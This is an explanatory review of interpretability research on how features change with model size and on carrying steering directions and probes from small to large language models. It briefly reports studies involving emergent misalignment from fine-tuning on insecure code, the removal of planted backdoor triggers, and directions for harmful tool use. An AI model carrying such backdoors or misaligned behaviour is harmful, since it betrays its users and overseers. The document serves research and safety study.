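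In the middle layers, the team found context neurons, which fire on most tokens of a certain kind of text, such as French, computer code or patents. One in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B fired on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. Setting a context neuron to zero made the model's predictions worse on that neuron's kind of text and hardly affected them on other text.

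Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons (524,288 against 12,288), so finding the same kind of neuron in a larger model is no reason to expect it to be equally important there. Several neurons in the larger model may carry the same information, and removing them together would test this.

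### Features that appear, split or stay the same

On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons, but the features did not all change in the same way.

Some facts about people, such as which of five sports an athlete plays, had a dedicated neuron only in sufficiently large models. The sport neurons fired on the sport in general as well as on players' names, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Removing single neurons for facts such as gender or occupation had little effect on the model's answers, so these neurons may only respond to a fact already computed elsewhere in the model.

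Results for the 16 parts of speech and the 21 compound words changed little with model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest the difference arises because models learn features roughly in order of how much they improve predictions. If so, even the smallest model would learn to recognize verbs, and larger ones would learn rarer features too.

For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models seemed to use fewer neurons than the large ones. The proposed reason is that large models split a feature into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. If these three uses were equally common, a neuron that detected one of them perfectly would have a recall of only a third and an F1 of 0.5 as a detector of capitals. The score would fall even though the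 large model represented capitals in more detail. Gurnee and colleagues propose this explanation but do not report finding the three neurons, so the evidence for splitting is weaker than for the other two patterns.

The method also slightly favours large models, because the team reported the best layer for each model, and the 6.9B model has 32 layers to choose from while the 70M model has six. A small rise in the score with size could therefore be luck, but a fall is more convincing because it goes against this bias.

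### Shared text and distillation

All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so their differences are easier to attribute to size. The shared text also makes their similarities harder to explain. Two models may both have a French neuron because both were trained on the same French transcripts of the European Parliament, and a model trained on other text might not have one.

Many newer small models have a further connection with larger ones, called distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to many possible tokens. If q is the teacher's probability for each token and p is the small model's, the loss is

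loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose a text reads "She poured herself a cup of tea". Ordinary training rewards only "tea" at the last position. A teacher model might give "coffee" 50% and "tea" 40%, so the small model also learns that "coffee" would fit.

Google used distillation to train Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the Gemma 3 models, as Meta did for Llama-3.2-1B. According to Meta's model card, Meta first pruned a larger model by removing parts of it, then used distillation, so the 1B model also started with some of that model's weights.

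Training a small model to match a teacher's probabilities rewards it for drawing the same distinctions as the teacher, including some it might not have learned from text alone. The small model can still compute the probabilities differently. To measure the effect, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, one with a teacher and one without, and compare each copy's latents with the teacher's.

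### Matching latents between Gemma 2 2B and 9B

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared public SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). Latents in a dictionary are numbered arbitrarily, so the researchers first had to match the latents in one model to those in the other.

They ran the same text through both models, recorded how strongly each latent fired on each token, and calculated the correlation between every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other. They then paired the two latents with the highest correlation, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. In a second version, several latents in one model could share a partner in the other.

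Son and colleagues next compared the latents' weight vectors. These have different numbers of dimensions in the two models and use unrelated coordinates, so a cosine between them would be meaningless. They used two measures that avoid this problem.

The first, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), starts with two tables that list the paired latents in the same order, one row per latent. It reduces each table to its main directions of variation, then finds a weighted sum of columns from each table such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. After finding several such pairs, it averages their correlations to get a score. A score near 1 means a linear transformation can turn most of one arrangement into the other.

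Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the distances between latents within each model. If the latents for "dog" and "cat" are close together in the 2B model and both are far from the latent for "tax", RSA tests whether the matching latents in the 9B model have the same pattern. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model. Nearby pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71, early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the 9B model averaged 0.37. Random pairings scored at most 0.034. RSA scores followed the same pattern but reached only 0.22, so the detailed arrangement of the latents was much less similar than one would conclude from SVCCA alone.

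The activation correlations used for the pairing were highest in late layers, with an average of 0.70 between layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B model. The latents' weight vectors, however, were arranged less similarly in these layers than in the middle ones. The finding that middle layers are most alike therefore depends on how similarity is measured.

Results also varied by topic. Latents for emotions and time had an SVCCA of 0.62 in one pair of layers, compared with 0.13 for random pairings. Latents for countries and people had an SVCCA of only 0.03 in another pair, below the random score. Son and colleagues suggest the models are unlikely to group countries with people, but did not test this explanation.

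### How shared text can produce a match

Two latents can match because both follow a pattern in the test text, even if the models compute them differently. For example, a test set of 1,000 tokens might include 100 from legal documents, 80 of them from court rulings. A latent in one model could fire on all the legal text, while a latent in the other fires only on the format of a court ruling. If each latent is either on or off, their correlation is 0.88, which looks like an excellent match. Yet only the first would fire on a collection of contracts.

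Son and colleagues' baseline of random pairings does not rule this out. Comparison with the baseline shows that pairing latents by activation finds some real correspondence, but the paired latents could just be responding to the same words. Models with random weights also have many latents tied to single words, so even two untrained models might have some matching latents.

Shared words alone probably don't explain the high SVCCA in the middle layers, because latents tied to single words tend to be more common in early layers, where SVCCA was low. Shared topics or document formats could still explain it. A better test would pair the latents on one collection of text and check the pairs on a very different one. To find out whether the models use two matched latents in the same way, researchers would have to change each latent and compare the effects on the models' predictions.

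### Explanations of latents in other languages

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used translated sentences to separate meaning from wording. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other exactly. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both written forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences.

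Karne recorded which latents were active on the last token of each sentence, then measured the overlap between two sentences with the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in at least one. If two sentences each activate 15 latents and share 8, their index is 8/22, or 0.36.

In Gemma 3 27B, two versions of a sentence that differed only in alphabet had an overlap of 0.73, averaged over all layers. The average was 0.63 for an English paraphrase and 0.50 for Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap for the English-Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57, slightly before the middle of the network.

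Karne repeated the measurement on Gemma 3 1B and 12B. In all three models, the alphabet mattered less than the language, and sentences with the same meaning overlapped much more than unrelated ones. The results varied more from layer to layer in the 1B model.

The second part of the study tested the explanations on Neuronpedia. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose explanations described a topic or meaning. These latents should also fire on the Serbian version. One latent in the 27B model, labelled "Olympic athletes", fired on a sentence about a skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic.

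The table shows how often the selected latents failed to fire on an English paraphrase and on Serbian, with the Serbian rate averaged over the two alphabets. Gemini Flash Lite wrote all the explanations.

| Approximate depth | Gemma 3 1B, English / Serbian | Gemma 3 12B, English / Serbian | Gemma 3 27B, English / Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% / 14% | 16% / 23% | 14% / 20% |
| 50% | 15% / 36% | 12% / 20% | 10% / 22% |
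| 65% | 7% / 37% | 9% / 26% | 8% / 22% |
| 85% | 6% / 54% | 10% / 33% | 8% / 26% |

In every model, latents missed Serbian more often than reworded English, and the gap was widest in the deepest layer tested. From the middle layers onwards, the problem was worst in the 1B model. At 85% of that model's depth, latents missed Serbian 54% of the time, about twice as often as in the 27B model. Distillation is unlikely to have caused this difference, since learning from a larger model should make a small model behave more like the larger one.

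The simplest explanation is that the 1B model represents Serbian less well, but part of the gap between the 1B and 27B models could also come from their dictionaries. The dictionaries all had 16,384 latents, which is many more relative to the width of the 1B model's residual stream. When Karne used a dictionary 16 times as wide for the 27B model, overlap between versions of a sentence fell at every depth.

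Some of the misses also reflect inaccurate explanations. Karne read 60 misses from the 27B model, and the concept in the explanation was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the others, the latent had fired on the English and Russian versions for some other reason. The English and Russian figures are also somewhat too favourable, because Karne chose latents that fired in those languages. Even so, using these explanations to search non-English text will probably produce more misses in Gemma 3 1B than in the larger models.

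### Comparisons in which more than size changes

Zeng and colleagues applied ScopeSAE, their method of choosing a layer for each token, to four models and found many more interpretable latents in the larger ones. They concluded that larger models contain more structure for an SAE to find. But they also gave the larger models wider dictionaries and allowed more latents to be active at once.

Their criterion for an interpretable latent may also favour wide models. They rescale each activation so that its squared length equals the number of dimensions, but apply the same threshold of 15 to every model. If the latents' directions have length one and hardly overlap, a latent with a value of 15 accounts for 225 units of squared length. The last column of the table gives those 225 units as a share of the activation's total.

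| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Interpretable latents | Share of the dictionary | Share of squared length at a value of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 433 | 6% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 5,319 | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 13,229 | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 14,022 | 43% | 5% |

To be counted, a latent must account for about a quarter of an activation in the smallest model but only a twentieth in the largest. The lower threshold could therefore explain part of the rise in counts. One of the two Llama models was also used as a teacher to train the other.

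*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an independent analysis, compares GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B, which is about 70 times as large. It uses 688 short texts that express the same ideas in different forms, such as a mathematical statement in symbols and in words. In both models, the latents most specific to one form of text seldom reappeared for another form of the same idea (the average Jaccard index was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma). Across all active latents, texts on the same topic were more similar than texts on different topics.

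The GPT-2 and Gemma comparison selected latents for being specific to one kind of text, which makes overlap less likely. Karne counted every active latent, so Karne's finding that many latents are active on the same meaning in different languages doesn't necessarily conflict with this result.

The analysis also found that texts grouped by topic at every layer tested in GPT-2 but only at the last layer in Gemma. This difference can't be attributed to size, because the models also come from different developers, five years apart, and have different training text, vocabularies and SAEs. Between 7% and 38% of Gemma's latents were active on a text, compared with about 1% in GPT-2, which makes all texts in Gemma look more alike. The earliest layer tested in GPT-2 was layer 6 of 12, so the result doesn't cover its early layers.

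### Similarities that distillation cannot explain

Gurnee and colleagues found word pairs represented in early layers and broader contexts in middle layers across Pythia models of very different sizes, none of which were trained with a teacher model. Shared training text could still explain some of the individual neurons, but it is less likely to explain the general order, because Lad and colleagues also found signs that early layers combine neighbouring tokens in models trained on other text.

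Son and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same approach on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and, as in Gemma 2, found the best match in the middle layers. Those models were trained without distillation, but they were trained on the same text, and one is little more than twice the size of the other. The gap between Gemma 2 2B and 9B is much larger, and there is no equivalent test across such a gap in models trained without distillation.

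The best independent evidence for latents that follow meaning across languages is Karne's repeat of the overlap measurement on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different developer, vocabulary and set of SAEs. The overlap for a change of alphabet was 0.48, lower than in Gemma 3 27B but again the highest of the four. Sentences with the same meaning again overlapped most in the middle layers. This pattern therefore does not require a common teacher at 8 billion parameters. The only result at one billion is from the distilled Gemma 3 1B.

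Models from different developers can also share individual latents. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE trained on activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, after learned maps had brought them into a common space. For 590 candidate latents, the sets of inputs that most strongly activated the same latent in two models had a median Jaccard index of 0.57. The candidates make up less than 2% of the dictionary's 32,768 latents, and the learned maps may have created some of the agreement.

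## Carrying findings from a small model to a large one

Son and colleagues matched latents between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This showed which latents fire on the same text, but not whether the two models use them in the same way. A more direct test is to convert a direction found in one model into the coordinates of another and check whether it still works.

### A linear map between two models

The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions in Llama-3.2-1B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B, so a direction from one cannot simply be added to the other. Researchers first run both models on the same texts and record an activation from each, usually at the last token and at a similar relative depth. They then fit a linear map that predicts the large model's activation y from the small model's activation x:

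y ≈ Mx + b

For these two models, the map M has 16.8 million entries. Ridge regression fits them by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries. The penalty limits overfitting, but it also shrinks M towards zero in directions where the training texts hardly vary.

A steering direction d is a difference between activations, so the constant b cancels and the carried direction is Md. A probe w follows a different rule because it turns an activation into a score, w · x. Carrying it requires a map in the opposite direction, x ≈ Ny + c, which gives

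w · x ≈ w · (Ny + c) = (Nᵀw) · y + constant

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) applied both rules to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using maps fitted on neutral text. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive under criteria set in advance. So a property may be easier to detect through a map than to control.

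### Eleven models and 110 pairs

The broadest test of this method comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-72B, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. They carried three tools:

- A refusal direction, which is the average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests.
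- A correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. It picks the best of several answers to science questions (ARC-Challenge) and to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).
- A sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

They worked halfway through the network for refusal, except in Qwen2.5-72B, and three quarters of the way through for the other two tools. They measured success by the recovery ratio,

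recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E_carried is the result with the carried direction, E_native is the result with the target's own direction, and E₀ is the result with neither. Llama-3.1-70B refuses 71% of harmless prompts when steered with its own direction. Suppose it refuses 2% without steering, which was the average across targets. A carried direction that makes it refuse 72% then has a recovery of (72 − 2)/(71 − 2), or 101%. That is the recovery the team found for the direction from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a seventieth as many parameters. In the opposite direction, recovery was 96%.

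The results depended heavily on the texts used to fit the map. The "general" map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Another version added unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal. The table shows averages over all usable pairs, with recovery in the first three columns and accuracy in the last. The target's own probe had an accuracy of 89.5%.

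| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
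| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

A negative recovery means that answers chosen using the direction were less accurate than those chosen using the target's own answer probabilities. The random controls had almost no effect on refusal, so arbitrary disturbance of the model does not explain the effect of the carried directions.

In one example, the team asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs in computer programming while steering it with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B. With the general map, the model listed the jobs as usual. With the relevant prompts added, it replied that it couldn't help, as it did when steered with its own direction.

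Recovery can be misleading because it compares two effects at only one steering strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) studied a similar ratio for directions moved from chat to agent tasks within one model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength. Armstrong and colleagues repeated one run over a range of strengths and found a recovery of 67% for the general map and 95% with relevant prompts. The advantage of the relevant prompts is smaller on this measure but still clear.

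### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how well the map's training texts cover the direction. Take the principal components of the source model's activations on those texts. Let aᵢ be the part of the source direction along component i, and sᵢ the total squared variation of the activations along it. Ridge regression keeps a share sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of that part. The coverage score c is the length of what remains divided by the original length:

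c = √(Σ (aᵢsᵢ/(sᵢ + λ))²) / √(Σ aᵢ²)

Suppose a direction has two components, 0.6 and 0.8, so its length is 1. If general text varies a lot along the first component (s₁ = 99λ) and little along the second (s₂ = 0.25λ), the map keeps 99% of the first component and 20% of the second. The result is (0.594, 0.16), which has a coverage of 0.62 and points 38 degrees away from the original. If extra prompts raise s₂ to 19λ, the map keeps 95% of the second component, coverage rises to 0.96, and the angle falls to about one degree.

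The team proved a bound on the error in the carried direction. If the two models' activations are linearly related on the relevant texts, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with the general map and 0.995 with the relevant prompts. In the best case, κ = 1, these values limit the angle to 28 and 6 degrees. For a larger κ the bound is looser and may say nothing at all.

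Coverage depends on the form of the text as well as its topic. The general questions included 600 from ARC, yet the general map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer, but the general texts contained only questions.

Across 3,500 refusal runs, those with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. A researcher can calculate coverage without labels from the target, before steering anything. But coverage does not predict which pairs of models will work well together, since with the general map it had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs.

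### How much a carried refusal direction proves

The 102% figure is weaker evidence than it seems for Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. The map learns where harmful and harmless instructions lie in the target, and the carried direction is the difference between where it sends the two groups. The target's own refusal direction is the difference between its activations on the same two kinds of prompt. Any map that predicts the target's activations well on such prompts will therefore produce nearly the right direction. This requires the source model to distinguish harmful from harmless text, but not to refuse anything.

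Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, so the team excluded it as a refusal target but kept it as a source. With the full set of relevant prompts, every run recovered at least 67%, including those with Mistral-7B as the source, so even a model that rarely refuses supplied a direction that made other models refuse.

The random directions in the experiment do not test this explanation. A better control would be a source model with random weights, or a list of the words in each prompt. If a direction mapped from one of these also steered the target, we would learn little about what trained models share. The 54% from the general map is better evidence of shared structure, because that map was fitted only on ordinary questions. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) likewise used maps fitted only on benign inputs to carry directions for harmful tool use from models with 8 to 9 billion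 parameters to related models with up to 70 billion.

Carrying the refusal direction also saves no work. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, a direction built in the target recovered 97%, compared with 103% for a carried one. Carrying the other two tools is more useful because their labels are harder to get. A carried ARC direction performed as well as one built from about 25 labelled questions in the target. A sentiment probe carried using 10 unlabelled reviews was nine percentage points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews.

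### Agarwal's size threshold

Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, found that steering transferred for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters but got worse below that size. Agarwal summarised the effect of steering as a win rate at a chosen strength, and Pinto argues that a result at a single strength does not identify what changed. The decline in smaller models could therefore partly reflect the strength used.

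In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, the two smallest targets, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered on average 97% and 102% of their refusal effect. This rules out a general size limit at 1.7 billion parameters. But Llama-3.2-1B was less reliable than its average suggests. With only 16 prompts of each kind, recovery fell as low as 44%, and Llama-3.2-1B was the target in most of the weakest runs.

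The source model's size did matter for correctness on ARC. Even with relevant prompts, directions from the two smallest models recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters averaged 86% or more. The small models' directions hardly worked on ARC even in the small models themselves. Llama-3.2-1B chose the right answer 37% of the time from its answer probabilities and 34% with its own correctness direction. Mapping a direction to another model cannot add a distinction that the source model fails to make, so a threshold like Agarwal's could arise from the concepts tested as well as from the map.

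### Random directions that worked as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested transfer between four models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed fine-tuned each on insecure code, after which it often put code in answers to unrelated questions. The difference between average activations before and after fine-tuning gave a direction for this behaviour. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of such answers by between 21 and 51 out of 115.

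Mapped directions also worked in six of 12 ordered pairs, with reductions of 13 to 46 answers. But in all six, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction, so the effect was not specific to the mapped direction. Directions from Llama-3.2-1B had no effect in any of the other three models.

| | Armstrong and colleagues, refusal | Syed |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1B to 72B | 1B to 3B |
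| Layer | Usually halfway through | Last |
| Texts used to fit the map | 5,400 questions, plus relevant prompts | 115 prompts |
| Change in behaviour | More refusals of harmless requests | Less unwanted code |
| Effect of random directions | About 1% of the target's own effect | At least half the mapped direction's effect |

Several of these differences could explain the results. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from writing unwanted code, but few would make it politely refuse a harmless request. The layer may matter too, since Armstrong and colleagues' maps explained 62% of the variance in the target's activations a quarter of the way through the network, 47% at the middle and only 34% at the end, where Syed worked.

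The length of the directions is another likely cause. When Syed tested Llama's own directions, random directions of the same length changed at most two answers. When the direction came from Qwen, random directions matching its length removed at least 23 in the same model. The mapped direction was therefore probably much longer than Llama's own, long enough that any vector of that length would disrupt the model. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every direction the same length relative to the target model's typical activation.

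Coverage may also have been poor, since 115 prompts are few for spaces of about two thousand dimensions. Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Repeating Syed's experiment at a middle layer, with a fixed length and a larger set of prompts that includes the fine-tuned models' activations, would show which matters.

### From Qwen3-1.7B to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest difference in model size so far. It describes a direction that makes Qwen3 models second-guess themselves less. Vitenko trained a two-part tool for layer 20 of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. One part describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to doubt its work, Vitenko edited the description to predict that the solution would continue. The steering direction is the average difference between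 the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions.

Linear maps carried this direction to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. On 400 mathematics questions, the direction reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 35% in these three models, while accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output 4% to 7% longer. In the 8B model, the carried direction reduced the number of tokens by 32%, compared with 27% for a difference-in-means direction built in that model.

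The result has limits. Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each model, and all four models belong to one family. The 400 questions were also easy for the larger models, which answered at least 97.8% of them correctly without steering. Steering with the direction lowered their accuracy on competition problems by 3.2 to 5.6 points.

The tool that describes and rebuilds activations transferred much less well. On web and chat text, it kept 0.632 of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B's activations, but only 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B model. Mapping activations to the small model and back without the tool kept 0.584 for the 8B model and 0.686 for the 30B model. Multiplying those figures by 0.632 gives 0.37 and 0.43, a little above the measured values. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from two separate losses, one from the maps and one from the tool.

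The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. Vitenko compared the small and large models at points where they read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. Differences between their descriptions correlated only weakly with this difference in behaviour (0.07 to 0.19). The tool mostly described the shared text.

### Carrying a whole dictionary

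Steering requires the map between two models to preserve only one direction. An SAE dictionary is closer to a tool that reads arbitrary activations, which requires the map to preserve nearly all directions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred entire SAEs from small models to larger ones in the same family. They mapped the large model's activation into the small model's space, ran the small model's SAE and mapped the reconstruction back. If the maps are x ≈ Ny + q and y ≈ Mx + b, where x is the small model's activation and y is the large model's, and the SAE has encoder E and decoder D, then the whole calculation is an SAE with encoder EN, decoder MD and adjusted constants.

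SAEs carried from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained, which was better than chance but clearly worse than an SAE trained on the 9B model. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the 2B model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's has 3,584, so a carried SAE cannot represent anything in at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions.

SAEs carried over from a small model were more useful as a starting point for training. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, training that started with the carried weights needed 30% to 50% less compute to reach an explained variance of about 0.9. The final dictionary still comes from training on the larger model.

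The coverage score suggests why a dictionary is harder to carry than a refusal direction. A researcher carrying a refusal direction knows which prompts to add to the data used to fit the map, but a dictionary has thousands of latents, and the researcher cannot choose relevant prompts for a latent whose meaning is unknown. The map will also shrink rare latents the most, because activations on general text hardly vary along their directions.

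A carried dictionary is also harder to check than a carried refusal direction, which can be tested by seeing whether the model refuses. The dictionary would need a separate test for each latent, and these tests would not reveal features that only the larger model has. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE latents or circuits, and they suggest these may need a different kind of map.

Results also vary more from concept to concept than averages show. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a smaller Gemma 2 model answer in a particular European language and transferred them to the 9B model. The transferred directions worked about as well as the 9B model's own for some languages and hardly worked for others, with few results in between.

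### The hypothesis of converging representations

Some researchers expect maps between models' representations to work better as models improve. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different goals converge on a shared representation of the world. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) connected this idea to steering in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, showing that simple linear maps can align concept directions across language models.

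Armstrong and colleagues' measurements partly support the hypothesis. Halfway through the network, a standard measure of similarity between two sets of activations averaged 0.84, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the texts. But a map fitted on one domain, such as arithmetic, usually predicted activations in another domain worse than guessing the average. The team concluded that the models' activations correspond only within the regions covered by the data used to fit the map.

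That failure may have more to do with fitting the map than with the models. A single map fitted on all nine domains explained 47% of the variance, while nine specialised maps explained 48% on their own domains. So one linear relation fits all nine domains about equally well, but a few hundred texts from one domain are not enough to find it. About half of the variation in one model's activations is still not linearly predictable from another's, at least with maps fitted on this much text.

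Distillation complicates the evidence from some pairs. Meta trained Llama-3.2-1B partly on the outputs of Llama-3.1-70B, so the 101% result comes from using a student model to steer its teacher. Distillation does not explain the overall result, though, since refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families.

### The proposal for small analogues of frontier models

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should require companies to release a small "analog" of every frontier model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, use the same training data and objectives, and learn from the large model by distillation. Companies would publish the analog's weights within one to three months of deploying the large model. Outside researchers could then study the analog, and the company could apply their findings to the large model.

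The case for the rule depends on the claim that safety methods reliably transfer to much larger models. When the proposal appeared, the direct evidence was limited to small target models. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred directions for refusal and for removing planted triggers between models with at most about 3 billion parameters. The other main experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite transferred steering directions to a model with 8 billion parameters. They also cite Bricken and colleagues for a near one-to-one match between features in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, but Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and did not make this comparison.

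The newer results for refusal and for shorter reasoning, in models of up to 72 and 235 billion parameters, make the claim more plausible for known directions. But fitting a map and applying a carried direction both require the large model's activations, which outsiders would not have. The company has them, but for a property like refusal it could build the direction in the large model from the same few prompts. The analogue would be most valuable for discovering properties the company had not thought to look for, but the evidence for transfer is weakest there.

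An analogue must also be larger than the models used in most feature research. For a frontier model with a trillion parameters, an analogue would have 5 to 50 billion. A model with one billion parameters would qualify only if the original had 20 to 200 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that an analogue might lack behaviours that appear only in the largest models, and models with one billion parameters lack many more.

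Upadhyay and colleagues' estimate of about $93,000 for an 8B analogue looks too low. It includes $70,000 for 5,700 hours of GPU time to train the model from scratch. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, which is a good rate for an H100, 5,700 hours are enough for about 170 billion tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, training the analogue on the same data would cost about $4 million. That is roughly 4% of the training budget they assume for the frontier model, rather than the 0.1% they estimate, but a frontier company could probably still afford it.

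Even without such a rule, a company could publish an analogue with a test of how well it represents the original. Outside researchers would propose directions they had found in the small model, and the company would report the recovery for each in the large model, along with results for random directions of the same length.

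## Abilities and behaviours that small models lack

Researchers cannot find the mechanism behind a behaviour in a model that never shows it. Before training an SAE on a 1B-class model to study planning or tool use, they need to know whether the model can do either.

### Test scores at 1 to 2 billion parameters

The table compares each of three small models with the next larger model in its family, all after instruction tuning. The scores, out of 100, come from Meta for Llama 3.2, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) for Gemma 3, and the Qwen team's model cards for Qwen3.5. The Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

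| Models | Task | Small | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 44.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Calling software tools (BFCL V2) | 25.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Multiple-choice questions about whole books (InfiniteBench) | 38.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | Competition maths (MATH) | 48.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | Writing database queries (Bird-SQL) | 6.4 | 36.3 |
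| Qwen3.5, 2B and 4B | Harder competition maths (HMMT, February 2025) | 22.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B and 4B | Customer service with tools (TAU2-Bench) | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B and 4B | Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 25.6 | 57.0 |

A model with a low score can still be useful for research if it solves enough problems to study. Llama-3.2-1B solves 44% of the GSM8K problems, which gives researchers hundreds of correct solutions to examine. The base version of Gemma 3 1B solves only 2% of similar problems in a multilingual set, compared with 35% for the 4B model, so the 1B model is of very little use for studying how models do arithmetic in several languages.

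Multiple-choice scores need more care because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k)/4

Llama-3.2-1B scores 38% on the book questions, but k, the share it answers correctly without guessing, is only 17%. More than half of its correct answers are therefore guesses, compared with about a fifth for the 3B model. A researcher looking for the latents behind the 1B model's correct answers would mostly be studying lucky guesses.

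Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of tasks. At 95% per step, it completes only 36%. A small model may therefore fail at a long task even though it can do each step, and the steps can still be studied individually. For example, Meta reports that the base Llama-3.2-1B finds a single sentence planted in a long text 97% of the time, and that the instruction-tuned version recovers 75% of the sentences when there are several. The model probably has a mechanism for looking something up, even if it can rarely answer questions about a whole book.

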